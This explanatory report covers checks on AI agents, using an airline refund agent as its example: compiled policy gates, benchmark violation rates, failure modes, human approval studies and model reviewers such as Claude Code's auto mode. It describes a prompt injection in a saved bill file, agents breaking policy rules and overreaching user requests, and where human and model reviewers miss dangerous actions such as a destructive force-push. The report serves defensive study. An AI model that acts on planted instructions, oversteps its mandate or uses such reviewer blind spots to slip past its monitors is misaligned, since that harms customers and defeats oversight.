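Comparing the compiled rules with hand-written ones can miss errors that both sets share. The airline policy forbids modifying basic economy flights but lets those customers change cabin. The compiled rule blocked the flight-update tool for every basic economy booking, so it also refused cabin upgrades that kept the same flights. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so the two sets agreed on those refusals. The developers found the error only after they had another model review refused calls and then checked its objections against the transcripts.

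Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, measured translation errors on a larger scale. Their system converted 714 sentences about who may do what, taken from public requirements documents, into formal access rules. Only 44.5% of the results exactly matched a human annotator's version, but many mismatches were harmless, such as `appointment_details` where the annotator had written `appointment_detail`. The researchers also compared each result with its original sentence and found that 77.0% had no problems and 95.7% were right about the main permission or duty. They marked the results themselves, with help from a language model, but without seeing which system had produced each one.

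The remaining errors can be serious. In one set of 120 deliberately broken rules, each rule gave access to more than its policy sentence allowed, such as a patient's whole record instead of an ID number. Structural tests from the team's earlier work caught only 11 of them, because the rules were well formed.

Back-translation did much better. Code writes each rule out as an English sentence, and a model judges whether the original sentence states it. This caught 109 of the 120 broken rules and flagged 2.3% of correct permissions. On the system's real output, back-translation and a few simple code checks together sent 75 sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 that contained errors. Three of the five missed errors were dropped conditions. An airline rule that allowed refunds "within 24 hours of booking" could lose its time limit in the same way and still look plausible to a reviewer.

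Another option is to have a model write tests for the rules. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) translated 389 policy sentences into Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, and 95.3% of the results compiled. Of those, 98.9% refused a request they should have refused, and 82.2% allowed one they should have allowed. The 98.9% is weak evidence of quality, because a policy that refused everything would score 100%. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say faulty tests caused most of the failures on requests that should have been allowed. They also plan to separate policy writing from test writing, because a model that misreads a sentence may repeat the mistake in both.

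Vague wording in a policy can cause errors when the policy is translated into code. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) describes a system that turns written safety rules into checks on photographs, and 86% of its translation errors involved undefined terms such as "large" or "many". Sorting the conditions before coding them should catch most such terms.

### Violations with and without the compiled gate

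*NOMOS* then used the compiled rules to gate the actions of an agent running on Gemma 4, a small open model. It measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, so the compiled rules were not used to evaluate themselves.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
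| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The airline agent made two-thirds fewer changes with the gate, so part of the improvement came from acting less often. A gate that blocked every change would have had no violations. Task completion didn't fall, which suggests that most of the blocked changes were unwanted, but an agent can complete many airline tasks without changing anything. When the developers repeated the test with Llama 3.3, the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs and still completed the task in 117 runs. At least 89 of those successful runs therefore involved no change to any booking.

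The retail result is more convincing on this point because the agent made almost as many changes as before, while violations fell by 79%. In both domains, the small changes in task completion in the table could be due to chance, although the airline agent became significantly more likely to succeed on two, three or four attempts in a row.

The airline's starting rate also depends on how strictly one reads the policy. The checker required a new confirmation for each change. If the policy lets one "yes" cover several announced changes, the rate without the gate is 36.8%, and the rate with it stays at 2.6%.

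Neither the gate nor the checker covers the whole policy. An audit of the retail checker found that it lacked two of the policy's rules, including one that restricts where refunds can go. Adding them to the checker raised the violation rate measured with the gate in place from 3.3% to 6.9%, because the gate's compiled rules lacked both as well.

Similarly, none of the ten airline rules covers the ban on offering compensation unprompted. The tool that issues certificates requires only the customer's confirmation, so the agent could make an improper offer and issue the certificate once the customer accepts. The compiler gives no error when it skips a clause, so the airline will find the omission only by checking each sentence of the policy for a matching rule.

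### A bill and an attack

In AgentDojo's banking tests, a user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. The compiled policy allows payments only to recipients named by the user or already in the account's history.

In the attacked version, the file contains an instruction to send money to a stranger's account. The agent tries to obey, and the gate blocks the payment. In the ordinary version, the file contains a real bill with an account number. The gate blocks this payment too, because the user hasn't typed that number or paid that account before. In both cases the agent found the recipient in a file, and the rule doesn't use any information that would distinguish the two cases.

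Successful attacks on the banking agent fell from 46.5% to zero. The share of ordinary tasks it completed also fell, from 79.2% to 70.8%, but with only 16 different tasks, that drop could be chance. Completion fell much further on Slack messaging, from 90.5% to 14.3%. Much of the ordinary work there involves links, people and channels that the agent found by reading, and the rule treats these as suspect.

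A confirmation screen like the one for Ana's account number would let the real bill through, but it would require another approval. Trusting the payment history also has a weakness, because an attacker who first sent the customer a small payment might appear there as a known party. The tests did not allow attackers to try this.

### Whether gates help agents finish their tasks

Hong and colleagues tested gates on the in-car and medical benchmarks as well as the airline tasks. A run again counts as a violation if it broke at least one rule that code could enforce.

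| Benchmark | Model | Violations, no gates | Tasks completed, no gates | Tasks completed, gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, in-car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, eight specific tools | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, two general tools | GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | 67% |

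The gains on CAR-bench and on the medical tasks with eight specific tools are statistically significant, but the others could be due to chance. Some of the violations may reflect missing information, because the researchers counted a run as unsafe when the agent couldn't supply a value the check needed.

Even without gates, the medical agent broke rules less often when its tools had specific purposes. It broke a rule in 39% of runs with two general tools that could send almost any request to the records system, compared with 23% with eight specific tools. On 50 tasks in which the user tried to manipulate it, the rates were 78% and 62%.

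Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates by hand for the τ²-bench airline tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. When they repeated the test with 750 new runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The first gain is therefore unlikely to have come from a lucky set of runs, but both tests used the same 50 tasks, so they don't show that the gates would work on new ones.

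One explanation for the gain is that a gate turns a silent mistake into a refusal that the agent can react to. In 78% of the failures without gates, the agent left the database in the wrong state and received no error message. Success rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the tasks where a gate blocked an action, while the change on the other tasks was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The gates did not help on τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls, such as cancelling an order that has shipped. The agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 with them. That difference could be chance, and much of it came from a bug in the gates that blocked some corrected retries. If the airline's booking system already refuses refunds on flown tickets, a second check adds little. But existing tools rarely enforce every rule. In the *NOMOS* retail test, 84%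 of the gate's refusals were for missing customer confirmation, which the tools didn't check.

Some agents never recover from a refusal. On one airline task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a way to end such loops. Once the agent has used up its retries, the gate permanently blocks the call and sends a person the full history of the conversation and the refusals.

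Most of these agents ran on models well behind today's best. Reddy and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which went from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, but they ran that test only once, so the true gain could be close to zero. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) used the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 in-car tasks. Its system raised success on a single try from the organisers' 60.0% to 66.7%, but it combined 25 code checks with a model reviewer and rounds of revision, so the gain can't be attributed to the code alone. Each turn also took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2. FORGE also raised average success on airline tasks with newer models.

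The gain in completed tasks depends on the model, and it is small if the agent seldom attempts forbidden actions or handles refusals badly. The gate is deterministic, so it blocks the same actions whichever model the agent uses. Upgrading the model doesn't fix mistakes in the gate such as a missing clause, and a rule that locks the login tools would stop any model. An airline that changes its agent's model can keep its gates but should measure task completion and refusals again.

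### Precision per gate

Reddy and colleagues checked every refusal against the benchmark's reference solution. A refusal was correct if the reference solution also avoided the refused change. If the reference solution made the change, the gate had stopped a legitimate action, and the refusal counted as a false block. A gate's precision is the share of its blocks that were correct.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Precision |
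|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Together, the five gates were right in 257 of 320 blocks, or 80%. An airline that looked only at this total would not notice that almost all of the baggage gate's blocks were wrong.

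The cancellation gate also produced nearly all of the improvement in task success, and it was the only gate whose removal made the agent do worse. Removing the passenger gate raised success by about four points, even though all nine of its blocks were correct. A change that small may be noise, and an airline may need the gate anyway to enforce its own policy.

Precision depends on the agent as well as the gate. Suppose a gate stops every bad refund and also refuses 1% of legitimate ones. If 20% of 10,000 requests are bad, the gate correctly blocks 2,000 and wrongly blocks 80, so its precision is 96%. If a better agent reduces the share of bad requests to 0.8%, the same gate correctly blocks 80 and wrongly blocks 99, and its precision falls to 45%. The airline should therefore also track the share of legitimate requests that each gate refuses, which is 1% in both cases.

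Precision also leaves out the violations a gate misses. These lower its catch rate, which is the share of violations it blocks. A gate that blocks only one obvious violation a year and misses a thousand others has perfect precision but a catch rate of about 0.1%.

### When the check itself fails

A gate can crash, lose its connection to the database or receive a record with a missing field. If it fails open, the agent's action goes ahead without the check. If it fails closed, the action waits or is refused.

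Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open so that bugs in them wouldn't block legitimate calls, and Bouchekir and colleagues did the same. That is reasonable in an experiment, but at an airline, any fault in the refund gate, including one an attacker had found a way to trigger, would let refunds through unchecked.

Sankar and colleagues chose to fail closed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which covers robots controlled by language models, also fails closed. This makes a system less available, because a half-hour database outage stops every refund for half an hour. *AuthGuard-R* reduces this problem by approving a few protective actions in advance, such as stopping the robot or asking a person for help, so that they can still run when the main check is down.

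The choice depends on how much harm a wrong action would do, how easily someone could undo it, and what a delay would cost. For the airline, reasonable defaults might be:

| Action | If the check fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a refund | Closed, and queue the request | The money is hard to recover and the customer can usually wait |
| Cancel a booking | Closed, and pass urgent cases to staff | Someone else may buy the seat |
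| Show a passenger's details | Closed | Nobody can take back a disclosure |
| Change a seat | Open, with a log entry | Staff can reverse it |
| Look up public flight times | Open | It alters nothing and reveals nothing private |
| Transfer the customer to staff | Open | It gets help to the customer |

A rule can also fail open without a crash, as the Cedar prohibition did when the number of flown flights was missing. A "forbidden" rule in *NOMOS* has the same weakness, and the flown-flight rule is of this type. The flown-flight rule would fail closed if it were rewritten as a precondition that keeps the tool locked until the record shows that the customer has flown no flights.

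The code also has to handle approved actions that fail. If the payment service stops responding halfway through a refund, the airline may not know whether the money has left, and an agent that tries again could pay twice. Sankar and colleagues' gate records each approved call before it runs, so the agent can't repeat a one-time payment while the outcome is unknown. In *NOMOS*, a customer's confirmation covers only one attempt, even if that attempt fails. In one run, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the *NOMOS* gate blocked the agent's silent retry. The agent then told the customer that it couldn't complete the booking and transferred the conversation to a person.

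### Tests to run before a gate goes live

Checks can be in place and still be inadequate. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems rely on a language model's output. In 82% of cases the program ran checks both before and after calling the model, but only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers had derived for them. A short set of tests would find many of the faults described above.

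- **Boundary cases.** Try a refund of exactly $500, a booking made 23 hours and 59 minutes ago, and a return trip after the outbound flight. Remove a field from the record, then disconnect the database, and confirm that refunds stop. Work out the expected answers by hand. In the *NOMOS* audit, a strong model wrongly ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline.
- **Legitimate exceptions.** Ask staff for cases they would approve but a simple rule might refuse, such as a flight that turned back, a parent who booked for a child, or a cabin upgrade on a basic economy ticket. Each one should get through or reach a person.
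- **Replay.** Run every rule on recorded conversations and list its refusals separately for each tool. Read a sample of them, starting with any tool for which the rule refuses most calls. Then run the gate on live requests in a mode that records its verdicts without blocking anything. Hong and colleagues used this kind of mode to count violations.
- **Precision per gate.** Have someone who knows the policy judge a sample of each gate's blocks, and a sample of the calls it allowed. Report the results for each gate separately, and repeat the exercise whenever the policy, the tools or the agent's model changes.

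## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

A gate that can't settle a request usually holds it for a person to review. That review is also a check, and researchers have started testing it by planting bad actions among the requests.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Claude Code can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who did coding work in a study environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

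Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, a model reviewer that decides on commands in the user's place. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The published counts give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

As Willison points out, auto mode still let 11% of the commands through. The testers caught only six of those 116, so requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. But the testers also had to review all the routine prompts, and someone who saw only the doubtful cases might do better.

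Testers refused about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but some of it could have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each planted command appeared, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

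Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, however, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. If airline staff behaved the same way, giving each employee fewer requests would help, but staff would still approve most of the bad requests.

### How far the result carries

With 1,053 testers, the margin of sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The study's design is a larger source of doubt, because some parts of it may have raised the figure and others may have lowered it.

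The testers didn't know the code and had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt and is more likely to understand it. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. In real work, a harmful command can look routine, and many sessions contain none.

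Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show how carefulness varies between people. One tester in seven may read every prompt, or every tester may read about one prompt in seven. In the first case, an airline could find its careful employees and give them the refund queue, but that wouldn't help in the second. Planting ten commands per person would show which is closer to the truth.

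The comparison with auto mode needs more caution than the result for human reviewers. Anthropic makes auto mode and published the study while announcing auto mode as the default. Auto mode is designed to block destructive and irreversible commands, so a test made of clearly dangerous commands suits it. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the human reviewers or auto mode wrongly blocked commands in these sessions.

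Anthropic supports the experiment with data from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. If people keep manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would have a higher rate of harm even with careful review.

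Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, despite a 13.6% catch rate. Reviewers may catch more when they check one change they know is critical than when they answer their sixtieth prompt of the afternoon.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the roughly 93% that Anthropic reported earlier. The high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

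By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands skip the prompt, and 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These users no longer review some or all of the agent's commands, so their catch rate for those commands is zero.

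The same product sometimes presents a plan before starting work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic treats this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, but people may also disagree with plans more often.

Interviews with developers support the second explanation. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from one company. The developers put effort into plans partly because a problem can have many workable solutions and they wanted a particular one. A developer may therefore reject a workable plan because they prefer a different approach. A prompt to run a test suite leaves much less room for preference.

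Plans probably also get more attention than command prompts, because they arrive less often and contain more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval designs and found that plans and previews of file changes carry the most information. Raw single-line commands carry the least, and they are what most products ask people to approve.

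But the 39% isn't a catch rate, because nobody knows how many of the rejected plans would have done harm. Researchers could test whether users catch harm by adding a harmful step to half of a set of ordinary plans. If users rejected 39% of the clean plans and 42% of the altered ones, they would mostly be expressing preferences. If they instead rejected 80% of the altered ones, they would be noticing the harmful steps.

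Even a careful reviewer of an agent's plan checks only what the agent proposes to do. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked, and afterwards they often treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. An airline employee who approves the plan "refund Ana's unused ticket to her original card" hasn't checked which ticket the agent refunds.

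### Rare targets and long queues

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. After many empty images, people tend to stop searching sooner and answer "nothing there" out of habit.

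People can miss rarer targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Training doesn't remove the problem. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers inserted 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital breast-screening service's normal work over nine months, and the specialists missed 30% of the cancers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that US airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect and that it has proved hard to reduce.

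These rates won't transfer exactly to refund requests, because reading a request is different from searching an image, but in both tasks the reviewer sees a long run of harmless cases with an occasional bad one. Suppose 80 of an airline's 10,000 daily refund requests are bad. If reviewers missed 30%, 24 would go through each day. A better agent would reduce the number of bad requests, but reviewers would probably miss a larger share of the rest. The overall rate can also hide very rare types of bad request. Refund fraud might turn up in one request in a hundred and a forged death certificate in one in five thousand.

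Rare bad requests are hard to catch even for a rested reviewer, and approval fatigue makes reviewers less careful as requests pile up, much as doctors come to dismiss drug alerts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle an agent's permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Survey respondents probably overstate their own care, so the true figures may be worse.

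Some systems learn from a user's past approvals which actions to allow automatically. Salerno and colleagues warn that if the user was tired or in a hurry when she gave those approvals, the system will learn a preference she never had.

### Automation bias and fading skill

A reviewer of an agent's request also sees what the agent has decided and may accept it even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers, some of whom trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One said he usually has to trust the model when it uses a software library he doesn't know.

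An agent's choices can also narrow what its supervisor looks at. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did half of a set of web tasks themselves and watched recordings of an OpenAI agent doing the other half. Each site contained a manipulative design, such as a box ticked in advance. Supervisors concentrated on the path the agent took and became less aware of manipulation elsewhere on the page. For forced registration, where the site falsely implies that the user needs an account, avoidance fell from 40% when participants worked alone to 25% when they supervised, though only about a dozen people were in each group. Avoidance of the ticked box rose from 33% to 80% under supervision, but the agent may explain part of that gain, because it had stopped to ask for confirmation on that task when tested alone.

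Over time, reviewers can also lose the knowledge they need to do their job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem among people who supervise automated industrial processes. Automation does the routine work, while the operator watches for faults and takes over when one occurs. The operator then needs to understand the process well enough to diagnose the fault and have enough practice to stabilise it by hand. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth around the target. These skills deteriorate without use, and automation has removed the daily work that maintained them.

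At the airline, employees who processed refunds by hand learned which fare rules interact and what an odd booking looks like. After two years of approving an agent's refunds, they may no longer notice when a fare difference is wrong, and new employees will never have learned to. A two-hour experiment can't detect this loss. The evidence for it among users of AI agents is mostly self-reports, such as one programmer's remark that her coding skills were "getting rusty".

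### Two independent experiments

That remark comes from interviews that preceded a controlled experiment. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a visible defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent defect that the tests didn't catch in the other two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality.

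The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An airline therefore can't find its bad approvals by asking employees which ones they were unsure about. Time was a better guide. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

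Programming skill seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need the skills of the job they supervise.

A visible failure made programmers more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

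Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94% of the actions that the day's tasks required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

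The three catch rates are far apart:

| Experiment | What people reviewed | How common the bad items were | Share they stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A command in unfamiliar code | One per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code, with the requirements and a way to test it | Silent defects in one task in three | 39% |
| Yan | A plain description of an everyday action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

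People did better when they had more usable information, but bad items were also more common then, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. The actions also differed in seriousness. Yan's overreach included buying a $25 lounge pass and phoning the airport to confirm a flight. A participant may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it, but nobody wants a command that destroys their work. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, while 88% approved the phone call.

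### Bad reviewers or bad conditions

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the design of agents and of the work around them makes good review nearly impossible. To judge a request properly, a reviewer has to know what the agent is trying to achieve, what it has already done, what this action will change and what could go wrong afterwards. Much of that information is buried in long logs that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. The reviewer usually has her own task too, and her employer may reward her for finishing it quickly. The paper also says that "oversight degrades the overseer", because letting the agent do the work takes away the practice she needs to judge it.

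Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the agent. If a developer trains a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the model will learn to write confident, simple summaries. Reviewers would then have even less information to judge by. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

On this argument, 13.6% is about what one should expect from strangers who see one line of text about code they don't know, and the figure reflects the prompt as much as the person. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers some support. Of its 290 incident reports, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises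 whatever the script contains.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people won't necessarily adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Users can assess search results at their own pace, but an agent asks them to authorise a step in a plan that is already running. Mitchell and colleagues say better explanations and logs would help but wouldn't solve the problem, because explanations and logs can be wrong and making them clearer doesn't make a reviewer less tired.

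Their case is strongest on missing information and weakest on lasting harm to reviewers, where they rely largely on evidence from older forms of automation, users' self-reports, and early work such as a brain-activity study of people writing essays with AI. Passi also co-wrote the interview study of 17 developers and *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which studies human oversight of agents in scientific settings, so agreement among these works is weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be.

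The rival view is that approving actions one at a time can't be fixed and should be replaced. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a fixed budget and argues that a system that sends her five requests a day protects better than one that sends five hundred. Its results come from a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, not from observing people. Anthropic's alternative is to have an AI model make routine decisions. Two facts favour replacement. Most testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts, and a better prompt can't help the many users who have turned prompts off.

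Yan's experiment shows that replacing approval prompts with standing rules can also go wrong. One group set rules in advance to "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for people asked to approve every action, yet their rate of blocking overreach was about 20 percentage points lower. Participants in the rules group had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Seeing fewer prompts did not make them stricter about each one. Yan assigned some of this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

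Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks for anything that doesn't need judgment, so that people can save their attention for the rest. The two camps disagree about whether a person with good information and decent conditions can reliably judge the remaining actions when they arrive in realistic numbers and few of them are bad.

An experiment could show much of what reviewers catch and miss. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes varying the timing and content of approval requests and measuring how many errors people detect. At the airline, employees would review refund requests, with one bad request planted in each session. Half would see the raw tool call, and half would see a plain description of its effect beside the customer's booking. Within each half, some would review ten requests and others two hundred.

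If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the fuller screen should raise the catch rate substantially, and decent working conditions should keep it high even in a long session. If the catch rate stayed near 14% in short sessions with the fuller screen, the case for replacement would be much stronger. About 25 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 14% to 50%. The researchers would also need to count the legitimate refunds people refused and repeat the test after several months to see whether their skill had faded.

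### What people still contribute

Reviewers do more than spot bad actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) notes that people also bring context, preferences and expertise, and can adapt when something unexpected happens. An airline employee may know that a flood closed the road to the airport that morning, or realise on the phone that the customer has confused two bookings. A check that sees only the record can't use those facts. Anthropic's testers had no such knowledge, so their 13.6% has little bearing on how much it helps reviewers.

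A useful reviewer can be the person the agent is acting for, rather than an employee. When an agent is about to cancel Ana's June trip instead of her May trip, Ana knows which one she meant. Similarly, when a site in the web experiment added an extra item to the shopping cart, 70% of people working alone noticed and corrected it, because they knew they had wanted only one.

People can also have the authority to make exceptions. A model may recommend paying a bereaved customer, but an employee has to decide that the airline will give up money its rules entitle it to keep. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that legal regimes, including the EU's data-protection law and its AI Act, rely on human oversight as a safeguard. That safeguard works only if the employee can approve exceptions. If each one needs two signatures and counts against her monthly figures, she will learn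 to refuse them.

Finally, a person can be held accountable for a decision, provided she had the information and time to make it. An employee who approves a refund every eight seconds takes the blame for decisions the agent has effectively made. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) observes that when approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the written policy describes. An airline could instead hold a manager responsible for the refund limits. If she reads a sample of the decisions each week and can switch the agent off, she has far more control over it than the employee clicking "approve".

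## Language models as reviewers between code and people

People who approve refunds one after another stop reading them, and code can't tell whether a customer asked for compensation. A model reviewer can read the whole conversation every time for the price of a model call, so some checks that require judgment no longer need a person for each case. The airline has to decide which judgments it can leave to a model and how much harm a wrong judgment could do.

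The models that disagreed about which regulations code can check might still agree on whether a customer's message asks for a hotel, because judging a case is a different task from classifying rules. It therefore needs its own tests. Most of the evidence on how models judge cases comes from coding agents, because Anthropic and OpenAI both sell one with a model reviewer built in.

### The layers of auto mode

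Auto mode, the reviewer in Claude Code that blocked 89% of the planted commands when paid testers refused 13.6%, appeared in March 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic describes a sequence of checks in which a model sees only what fixed rules have not already allowed:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and any narrow commands the user has permitted. Auto mode ignores permissions broad enough to run any code, such as one covering every Python script.
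2. Fixed rules also allow edits to files inside the project folder, because version control keeps the earlier versions and a developer can review them.
3. Everything else goes to a model reviewer, including shell commands and web requests. Its first stage gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage blocks the action, a second stage reads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

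When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. The program stops the agent and asks the user only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. If the reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous action, no person sees it before it runs.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve its actions, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. These removals also leave the reviewer with less context. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

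### Error rates by stage

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but the reviewer then misses more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepts that trade because developers would abandon a tool that interrupted them constantly. For its largest refunds, an airline could instead send everything the first stage flags to an employee.

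The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure, but also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

Some blocks occur because the reviewing model gave no usable answer, not because it refused the request. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a small model to review 160 requests and explain its decisions in a set structure. It gave no usable answer on at least 117 of them, and the system blocked all of those. Counting only blocked requests would have made the reviewer look strict, so an operator should count unusable answers separately from refusals. Forcing the output into a fixed format made every answer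 usable.

### "Clean up the PR"

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

Suppose a developer tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes awaiting review). The agent tidies the history of the changes and then force-pushes, which overwrites the copy on the shared server and can erase a colleague's work. The reviewer correctly identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the clean-up request as permission, although the developer may only have wanted a clearer description and fewer stray comments. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

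The airline would have the same problem if a customer wrote "please just sort out my Lisbon booking" and the agent decided to cancel it. A confirmation button would avoid the need to judge whether the customer had asked for a cancellation.

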